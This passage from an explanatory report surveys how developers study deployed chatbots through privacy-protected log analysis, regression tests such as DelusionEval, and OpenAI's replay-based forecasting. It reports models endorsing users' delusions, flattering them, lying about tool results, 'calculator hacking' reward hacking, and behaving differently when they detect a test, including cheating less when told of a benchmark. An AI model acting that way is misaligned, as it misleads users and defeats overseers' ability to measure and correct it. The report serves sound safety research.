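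This protection removes a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public conversations and compared it with a simplified Clio. Without noise, Urania recovered 91% of the topics the simplified Clio found. At the weakest privacy setting it recovered 72%, and at the strictest only 8%, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5 when its separate steps are added up. A fixed keyword list also makes unknown failures harder to find, because a description can't mention a new kind of failure if no word on the list fits it.

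Google's newer tool, described in *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), loses detail more gradually as privacy gets stricter. A model chooses keywords freely, the tool removes the rare ones, and a model proposes topics from the rest. Stricter privacy then produces broader topics instead of nearly random groups. If privacy is so strict that no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, and an analyst who didn't know this might mistake plausible guesses for findings from the conversations.

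A guarantee for one conversation is also weaker than a guarantee for one person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that a user with many conversations can affect Urania's output at several stages. If someone has 50 conversations in a sample and ε is 0.04 for each, the limit for that person is roughly 50 × 0.04 = 2, so their data could make a result about seven times as likely. Calliope's operators can choose to protect all of a person's conversations together, but this requires more noise.

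Strict privacy limits are more practical with a very large sample, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini and kept the total ε at or below 0.04. But they were looking for common ways people make and edit images, which are much easier to detect through the noise than a rare failure.

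### Disempowerment and emotional use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for harm Claude itself might do. They asked how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt the model's moral judgements, or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the harm happened.

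The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe ratings were most common for false beliefs, at about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Roughly one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

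Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human label. This standard is lenient, because on a four-level scale a grader that always answered "mild" would meet it on everything except the severe cases. The result is therefore weak evidence that Claude recognised severe cases, which matter most. The first filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

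The descriptions may be more useful to a developer than the rates. In one group, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In another, people sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A researcher could write a test for either pattern without reading anyone's chat.

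Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, much as people had approved of GPT-4o's flattery. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the people who give ratings had changed.

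An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), combined an automated scan of over 3 million conversations for emotional cues with a survey of more than 4,000 users. It also included a randomised trial in which close to 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. A study that treats each conversation separately would miss this, because it wouldn't show whether a thousand intense conversations came from a thousand people or from twenty.

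The trial also measured people's well-being directly and found that the effect of talking to ChatGPT by voice depended on users' emotional state at the start and on how long they used it. Researchers could not have established this from conversation logs, no matter how many they scanned.

### What these methods miss

Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and Anthropic did the same when it later ran studies for outside researchers. These studies may therefore miss failures such as a coding agent wiping a company's database. In the later studies, Anthropic included conversations with Claude Code, its coding agent, only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. People who refuse may well be those with the most confidential work.

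Old and deleted chats can be missing too. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated ones to study a year-long trend. Researchers lose access to a deleted chat once the developer erases its copy, and people may be especially inclined to delete chats that upset or embarrassed them.

Much harm also happens after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user came back to the same chat and expressed it. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had come to believe something false, and they regard this figure as a lower bound. The people who donated their logs to Moore and colleagues, by contrast, could say afterwards that they had been harmed.

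Rare failures are the hardest to find, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for a single case of extreme misuse. Even a few dozen cases may fall below the minimum group size, or Anthropic may merge them with unrelated conversations to make a large enough group. Grouping by topic can also hide them. If Claude occasionally invents a tax rule, those chats will be grouped with thousands of harmless ones about tax. An analyst could separate them by asking whether Claude invented any rules, but would first have to suspect that it did.

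After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it would substantially increase the minimum sizes in future studies. Larger minimums will protect users better but hide more of the rare failures. The authorised safety staff can work without minimum sizes, so this limit mostly affects researchers.

### How much time this saves

Of the delays that make up loop time, Clio mainly shortens the wait for somebody to notice a failure. Suppose a failure becomes visible once m cases have accumulated. If it occurs in a share p of conversations and the developer analyses s conversations a day, the wait is about

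t = m / (p × s)

days. The table applies this to an imaginary service with 10 million conversations a day and a minimum group size of 50. It assumes that all the cases end up in the same group, so real waits would be longer.

| How often the failure occurs | Wait if the developer analyses every conversation | Wait if it samples a million a week |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,300 conversations | 10 minutes | 11 hours |
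| Once in 200,000 | 1 day | 70 days |
| Once in 10 million | 50 days | Nearly 10 years |

At the 2024 price, analysing every conversation would cost about $4,900 a day, which a large developer could easily afford. Researchers would then wait very little for data on fairly common failures, and most of the remaining delay would come from people deciding which groups deserve attention.

The later steps gain less. A good description may hint at the cause, but an engineer who sees only the description can't replay the conversation that went wrong. Either someone with access to the original has to replay it, or the engineer has to invent a similar case and hope it triggers the same failure.

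### Who can see the results

Within Anthropic, researchers who use the tool see groups and counts, and only a small number of authorised staff can open individual conversations. Outsiders long had to rely on what companies published. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that researchers complain that companies release only the data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford.

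*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how, in 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could not veto a finding for being embarrassing. It reviewed every description of a group of conversations, altered or removed fewer than 5%, and published the rest.

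The work was slow, partly because every set of questions and results needed a privacy review. The partnerships began in February, and the first results appeared in August. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody may read the conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

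The pilot only partly addresses Reuel's complaint. The outside researchers chose the questions, but Anthropic selected the researchers and drew the samples, and its model labelled the conversations.

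## Turning a known failure into an offline test

A developer may learn from its logs that its chatbot confirmed some users' belief that relatives were persecuting them. To find out whether the next version will do the same, before it can harm anyone, researchers can turn the old conversations into a regression evaluation, an offline evaluation that checks whether a known failure has returned. Software engineers have long done something similar, usually adding a test for each bug they fix and running that test on every later version.

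A language model is harder to test than ordinary software because there is rarely one correct reply and the conversation before it may run to hundreds of messages. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built an offline test from the chat logs of 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The logs come from the earlier study of delusional spirals.

### From chat logs to scores

The work had seven parts:

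1. To collect cases, software cut the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each behaviour, it picked windows where that behaviour was especially frequent. For the self-harm and violence tests, the user also had to have expressed suicidal or violent thoughts earlier on.
2. To define the behaviours, the researchers took 16 codes from the chat-log study, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.
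3. To remove personal data, they had software replace names and other identifiers with invented ones. Eight team members then read the windows, caught what the software had missed and confirmed that each window showed the behaviour. They kept at most 50 windows per code.
4. They fixed the conversation up to each message from the user. A window with ten user messages therefore gives ten test items, each of which includes the original chatbot's earlier replies.
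5. The model under test writes the next reply. The researchers score this reply but never build on it, because the next item continues from the original transcript.
6. A model grader, GPT-5.1, rates from 0 to 10 how clearly the reply shows the behaviour.
7. To validate the grader, researchers compare its labels with people's labels.

This produced 677 test conversations with an average of 18.6 messages. Only 589 of them are unique, because some serve for several behaviours.

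The score for a behaviour a is the share of replies that show it:

Sₐ = (Σₕ Σᵤ sₐ,ₕ,ᵤ) / (Σₕ Uₕ).

Here s is 1 if the grader's rating of reply u in conversation h reaches the cutoff for that behaviour, which is 5, 7 or 9 depending on the behaviour, and 0 otherwise. Uₕ is the number of replies scored in conversation h. Longer conversations count for more in the score. If a model shows the behaviour in 6 of 10 replies in one conversation and 1 of 5 in another, its score is 7/15, or 47%, while the average of the two conversations' rates is 40%.

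The grader, GPT-5.1, is a weak point. Moore and colleagues report that it agreed with people 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566, but those figures are for Gemini 3 Flash, which did the labelling in the chat-log study. On the 16 codes used here, GPT-5.1 agreed with people slightly more often (79.8%) but had a lower kappa (0.509). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement for GPT-5.1, compared with 50% for Gemini.

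Wrong labels distort a comparison between models mainly when they affect some models more than others, which may be the case here. Queen and Zou found that models acting as judges increasingly favour their own output, and the grader, GPT-5.1, comes from the same company as GPT-5.4, which did best on much of the test. The bias may be small, because the grader was spotting a behaviour rather than rating quality. Grading one model's replies cost less than $40, so using a second grader from another company would be a cheap check.

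A score of zero isn't always the aim either. When a user announced 30 days of sobriety, GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated them, and the grader gave the reply 10 out of 10 for "positive affirmation", which counts as sycophancy. A model can also get low scores for harmful behaviours by being unhelpful. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had the lowest sycophancy score, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the replies where it should have. A test suite therefore needs to measure good behaviour as well as bad.

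### What DelusionEval found

The table gives the share of replies that showed three of the 16 behaviours. Higher is better only in the last column.

| | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
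| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

Newer models were not always better. Across all four delusional behaviours, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 about 50%, and GPT-5.4 15.6%. Larger models were not reliably safer, and longer reasoning before answering made little difference. Qwen3.5-397B's written reasoning, which the researchers could read, often justified a bad reply by treating the conversation as fiction. When one user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception", the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but its reply stayed in character and called her "my love, my messenger".

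GPT-5.4 did worse in longer conversations. In the main test, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. The failure rate rose to 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 messages that preceded the window.

The extra messages might do this simply because there are more of them, or because they contain more examples of a chatbot behaving badly, which the new model then imitates. To separate these explanations, Moore and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method, to estimate the effect of conversation length while holding the chatbot's earlier behaviour constant. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. So the length of the conversation seems to have an effect of its own.

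The 41.1% figure is less certain than it looks. Only conversations with 350 earlier messages could count towards it, and people who write that much to a chatbot may be harder to help. The self-harm tests also come from only six people.

There is separate evidence that context matters for ordinary users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025), the same study that MIT EECS described, tested models on two weeks of conversations from 38 people. A stored profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more inclined to agree. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added context was artificial. A regression evaluation made of single questions would miss both effects.

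### The selection trap

In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the scored replies showed the delusional behaviours. At least 64% of the test conversations were with GPT-4o, but when Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same conversations again, the rate was only 50.3%. They had expected a drop because they had picked conversations that went badly.

An invented example shows why picking bad conversations has this effect. A chatbot has 1,000 conversations. In half of them it has a 20% chance of endorsing a delusion, and in the other half a 60% chance. It does so in 100 of the easier conversations and 300 of the harder ones, and a researcher makes a test out of these 400. The chatbot's original failure rate on the test is 100%, because the researcher kept nothing else. If the same chatbot takes the test, its expected rate is

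(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 50%.

The chatbot hasn't improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which is unrelated to regressions between versions of a model.

A developer that compared GPT-5.4's score of 15.6% with the original transcripts would see a drop of 70.6 points. Slightly more than half of that drop, 35.9 points, also appears when GPT-4o is retested. The remaining 34.7 points (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6) are the difference between the two models under the same conditions, which is still a large improvement.

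Selection may not explain the whole gap between the two GPT-4o figures. Moore and colleagues note that their test lacks the system prompt, the memory of other conversations and perhaps the exact version of GPT-4o that people had used. The version they ran dates from November 2024, before the sycophantic updates of spring 2025. If many of the conversations took place with those later versions, part of the gap is a real difference in behaviour, and the test understates how badly the product behaved. A developer that had kept the version people used, along with its settings, could check this by running the test on it.

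Rerunning the old model doesn't remove all the bias. In the invented example, the chatbot fails in 40% of all 1,000 conversations but in 50% of the test, because the test contains a larger share of the conversations it handles badly. A rival that also fails 40% of the time, but in unrelated conversations, would fail about 40% of the test and look better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on conversations in which earlier Claude models had flattered users, which could have favoured the new model in this way. Developers can reduce the bias by including failures from several models, or avoid it by replaying a representative sample of traffic, which can be used for forecasting.

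### The tests OpenAI added in October 2025

When OpenAI published its figures on users in distress, it announced that its standard safety tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. The standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model grader checks each reply in the new tests against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that don't break them. The August version of GPT-5 launched before these tests existed, so OpenAI could only run them on it afterwards.

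OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported the next models' results sixteen days after the announcement. OpenAI compared each model with its direct predecessor and also took early measurements during A/B tests with live users.

| Test | New model | Predecessor's score | New score | Early live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.4% | 88.3% | Slight improvement, low confidence |
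| Mental health | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 46.6% | 68.4% | Slight improvement, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.1 Instant | 98.6% | 94.5% | Regression, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 81.2% | 78.5% | Improvement, high confidence |

The regression tests showed that GPT-5.1 Instant failed about twice as often as its predecessor on the mental health conversations (11.7% against 5.6%) and nearly four times as often on emotional reliance. OpenAI called these regressions slight and released the model, while promising to keep measuring. A test can help find a regression sooner, but people still have to decide how large a regression they will accept.

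In two of the four rows, the offline and live results point in opposite directions. Low confidence may explain the disagreement for GPT-5.1 Instant, because bad replies to people in distress are so rare that a small A/B test catches few of them. Low confidence doesn't explain the disagreement for GPT-5.1 Thinking as easily.

Both kinds of result can be correct, because OpenAI chose its test conversations for being hard. They are typically very long, and the earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 sensitive conversations is as hard as this. The old model fails in 5.6% of the hard ones and 0.10% of the rest, and the new model in 11.7% and 0.08%. The overall failure rates are then

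0.001 × 5.6% + 0.999 × 0.10% ≈ 0.106% for the old model, and

0.001 × 11.7% + 0.999 × 0.08% ≈ 0.092% for the new one.

The new model does twice as badly on the offline test but 13% better in live use. Likewise, an offline score of 88.3% doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 11.7% of people who are mentally ill. OpenAI warns alongside its tables that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

It still makes sense to test hard cases. Signs of psychosis or mania are so rare that a random sample of messages would contain hardly any, and most models would probably answer those few adequately. A test of 1,000 difficult conversations gives engineers many failures to study, and people may come to the most harm in conversations like these.

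Scores from different documents are hard to compare. OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 at 50.7% for emotional reliance in October and at 68.8% in November. The model presumably hadn't changed, so the prompts or the grading probably had. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change. A developer that wants to track a failure over several years has to rerun the old models whenever it changes the test.

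### How tests lose their value

When nearly every model passes a test, the test is saturated and can no longer show which of two good models is better. If one model fails 5 of 1,000 prompts and another fails 10, the second may be twice as bad, but two equally good models would often differ by that much by chance. OpenAI created harder tests, called Production Benchmarks, because its earlier ones had become "relatively saturated", a point it repeated in its system card for GPT-5.5. Hard tests can saturate quickly too. OpenAI designed its emotional reliance test so that models would not score near 100%, but the updated GPT-5 scored 97.6% in the first result the company published. A saturated test can still show that an old failure has come back, as the emotional reliance test did with GPT-5.1 Instant.

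A test can also become less useful when developers train on it. If they use the test conversations in training, or reward the model with the same grader, the model may learn to score well with that grader without learning to help anyone. The usual protection is to keep some conversations out of training. Moore and colleagues share their anonymised conversations only under a data use agreement, which protects the participants and should also make the text less likely to end up in training data.

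The way people use a model also changes, so developers have to keep extending their tests. OpenAI first included tests designed for users under 18 in an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. DelusionEval doesn't include memory systems, although a stored profile had the largest effect in Calacci's study, so a developer that adds memory to its chatbot could keep a perfect score on it while users get worse replies.

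Queen and Zou have measured how long known weaknesses last. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original experiments on models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they calculated

e = size of the effect in current models / size of the effect in the original paper,

and they called a finding expired if e had fallen to 0.2 or less. By this measure 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. In 2023, for instance, 55% of the references in literature reviews by GPT-3.5 were fake. Recent models rarely invent references when they receive the same prompts.

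Gubailovsky (2026) reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider that the expired findings lasted about 16 months on average after publication. Models stopped overthinking simple sums within six weeks of the paper that described the problem, while a stereotype of Black women as "resilient" persisted for more than three years. The average understates how long a typical weakness lasts because it excludes the 28 findings that have not expired. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication.

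Only one kind of sycophancy has grown, the habit of fitting praise to the user's preferences, despite the article's headline that models flatter people more and more. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception no longer hold. A model that praises every poem would score well if its developer tested only whether it abandons correct answers under pressure.

Most of the findings that no longer hold concern abilities, such as arithmetic or finding a fact in a long text. Those that still hold mostly concern preferences and judgement, which are harder to score automatically. Some models may also have learned the published examples, such as the well-known question about the number of r's in "strawberry". Researchers can't tell a fixed weakness from a memorised answer by repeating the original prompts, so they also need new prompts of the same kind.

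### Which failures get a fast loop

Once a test exists, it is cheap to run. A standard run of DelusionEval cost between $34 and $228 per model, including grading, so a developer could try a dozen candidate fixes for less than $3,000. Building the test was slow, however. The researchers began collecting logs in September 2025 and published DelusionEval in August 2026, more than a year after newspapers first described such cases. A developer could use its own logs instead of finding volunteers, but people would still have to read the conversations and check the grader.

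This method works best for failures that leave all their evidence in the text or on the computer, such as a model praising a bad business plan, or an agent deleting a database in an environment that engineers can rebuild. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card has sections on avoiding accidental data destruction and on hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. Once a failure has an offline test, an AI agent can propose a fix, test it and try again many times a day, much as Chen and colleagues' agents did with failures that already had benchmarks.

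Other failures are still slow to work on after they are discovered. If clinicians disagree about what a good reply is, engineers need new human judgements every time they revise the definition. When the harm depends on months of stored memories, the test has to reproduce those memories, which are private and hard to fake. Some harms, such as a user growing lonelier over several weeks, don't appear in any single reply.

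A fixed transcript also can't show how the user would have reacted to a better answer. In DelusionEval, the user's next message always responds to the original chatbot. A model that would have calmed the user down at the third message still has to answer the twentieth, even though its own replies might never have led there. OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6 include mental health conversations in which a simulated user replies to the model. These are nearly as fast to run as a fixed transcript, but a simulated user may be persuaded by a sensible reply sooner than a real person would. Researchers can check this only against new conversations with real people.

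## Estimating failure rates before release by replaying past conversations

A developer needs a sample of ordinary conversations to forecast how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, because a test built from conversations that went badly can't measure that rate.

OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. It takes a recent ChatGPT conversation, such as one in which a user asked whether his train ticket was refundable, and deletes the old model's answer. It then gives the question to the unreleased model and grades the new answer. The forecast is the share of bad answers across several hundred thousand such replays. OpenAI announced the method in June 2026, and Williams and colleagues published a full account in July.

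### The five steps

Call the new model X and the released model Y.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest. The part they keep is called a prefix.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.
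4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and settle on a grading prompt for each. A model grader then counts how many replies show each kind.
5. If OpenAI releases X, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write X→Y for X answering Y's conversations, so 5.4→5.2 means that GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from GPT-5.2. For a category of misbehaviour c, the forecast is r_c(X→Y) and the rate in real use is r_c(X). They measure the error as a factor,

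max(r_c(X→Y) / r_c(X), r_c(X) / r_c(X→Y)),

which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer.

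Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI restricts, such as sexual material, help with violent crime and replies that reinforce delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful behavior, such as inventing search results or claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4 the researchers preregistered their forecasts, which means that they filed them publicly, together with the rules for judging them, before they looked at the outcomes. They had three hypotheses:

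- The simulation would beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.
- It would beat a forecast based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about one in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies.

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The test was fair because the revised forecasts were made blind. But a manager deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

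### What the simulation got right

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5-fold between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. Challenging Prompts exist for only nine of the categories, and in those the simulation was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

The second comparison rests on 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the hard prompts 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any hard prompt, so the test could not detect a change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. The extremism results still show a real weakness in the hard-prompt test, because its failure rate stayed at zero while extremist content in live use rose, fell and rose again.

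The simulation also forecast the rates themselves, with a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, according to OpenAI. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
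| Stating things it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The top row is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

### Why "no change" was hard to beat

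Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the simple forecast that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked and K is the number that showed the misbehaviour. The score is high when the forecast made the actual count look unlikely, so lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better).

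The simulation would have had the better average without one category, which covers statements the model believes to be false. The simulation predicted that the rate of these statements would fall by half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but it rose slightly.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that assuming no change is hard to beat in those cases. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than that assumption was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9.

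That defence is reasonable, but before release a developer can see only which rates the simulation predicts will change, not which ones will. By a count from the paper's figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. This count is harsh on the method because it compares a simulated rate with a real one, so any flaw in the simulation looks like a change in the model. For their direction results, Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates for both models, which cancels some of the flaws, and a developer would be wise to do the same.

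The simulation forecast rates more accurately than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. A user who asked for 18% of 64 pounds might get the right answer but wrongly believe that ChatGPT had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

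Calculator hacking is a good case for the audit in step 3 because few people would think of writing a test for it. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer older conversations and found that the audit would have flagged the behavior before the release. The older conversations didn't need to contain any calculator hacking, because it appeared in GPT-5.1's new responses.

The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is limited. Calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, was fairly common, and they already knew about it when they ran the audit. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, as they had predicted, but that conclusion relies on the assumption that the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

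The same habit produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the habit had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, when it had actually become three times as common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the old model's release, or because the simulation differs from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations after its release. The total error is then a product of two factors:

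r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor measures the effect of the change in conversations by comparing old and new ones in the same simulation. The second measures the effect of flaws in the simulation by comparing it with live use on the same kind of conversations. Suppose the real rate is 20, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and replaying GPT-5.2's gives 15. The factors are 1.5 and 0.5, and their product is 0.75. The forecast is only a quarter too low because using the older conversations raises the estimate by half, which partly offsets a flaw in the simulation that halves it.

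The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from flaws in the simulation. Without those flaws, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

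However, the conversations change over time. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations, and OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.5 system card that its replayed results reflect one point in time.

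OpenAI has kept using the method. Its GPT-5.6 system card includes forecasts based on ChatGPT conversations and internal traffic, and its GPT-6 Astra system card, from September 2026, includes forecasts based on its employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or may be. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

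Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use in three ways. In the first, a separate copy of the model read a whole conversation and judged whether it came from a test or real use. For every kind of traditional test, it classed at least 98.9% of conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

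The other two measures used GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations, the model explicitly reasoned that its alignment was being tested. It engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how it is being overseen or graded, in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

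In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and a perceptive model might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

Newer models are better at noticing when they might be being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit sessions, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the 43% figure doesn't show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse,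 or by how much.

Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the test measured substantially improved its results, and a wrong description substantially worsened them.

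A small experiment on another model found that mentioning a test made the model look much safer. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The two studies may agree more than they seem to, because a line about measuring behaviour also hints at the test's purpose. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative. But if a single line can have such an effect, developers have good reason to test models in conversations without such clues.

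### Replaying the work of coding agents

Researchers can often replay a chatbot conversation from its text alone, but a coding agent's session also depends on files, databases and outside services that are hard to recreate. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions would be dangerous because it might leak or delete data during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulating model makes up a plausible result. It has four aids:

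- The record of the original session lets it return the same result for the same command. It can also reproduce the original breakdowns, such as a service that stopped responding, which matter because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time lets it run many commands for real, in isolation.
- A database of past commands and results from other sessions shows it what such results usually look like.
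- Read-only access to network services lets it look up what a request would probably have returned.

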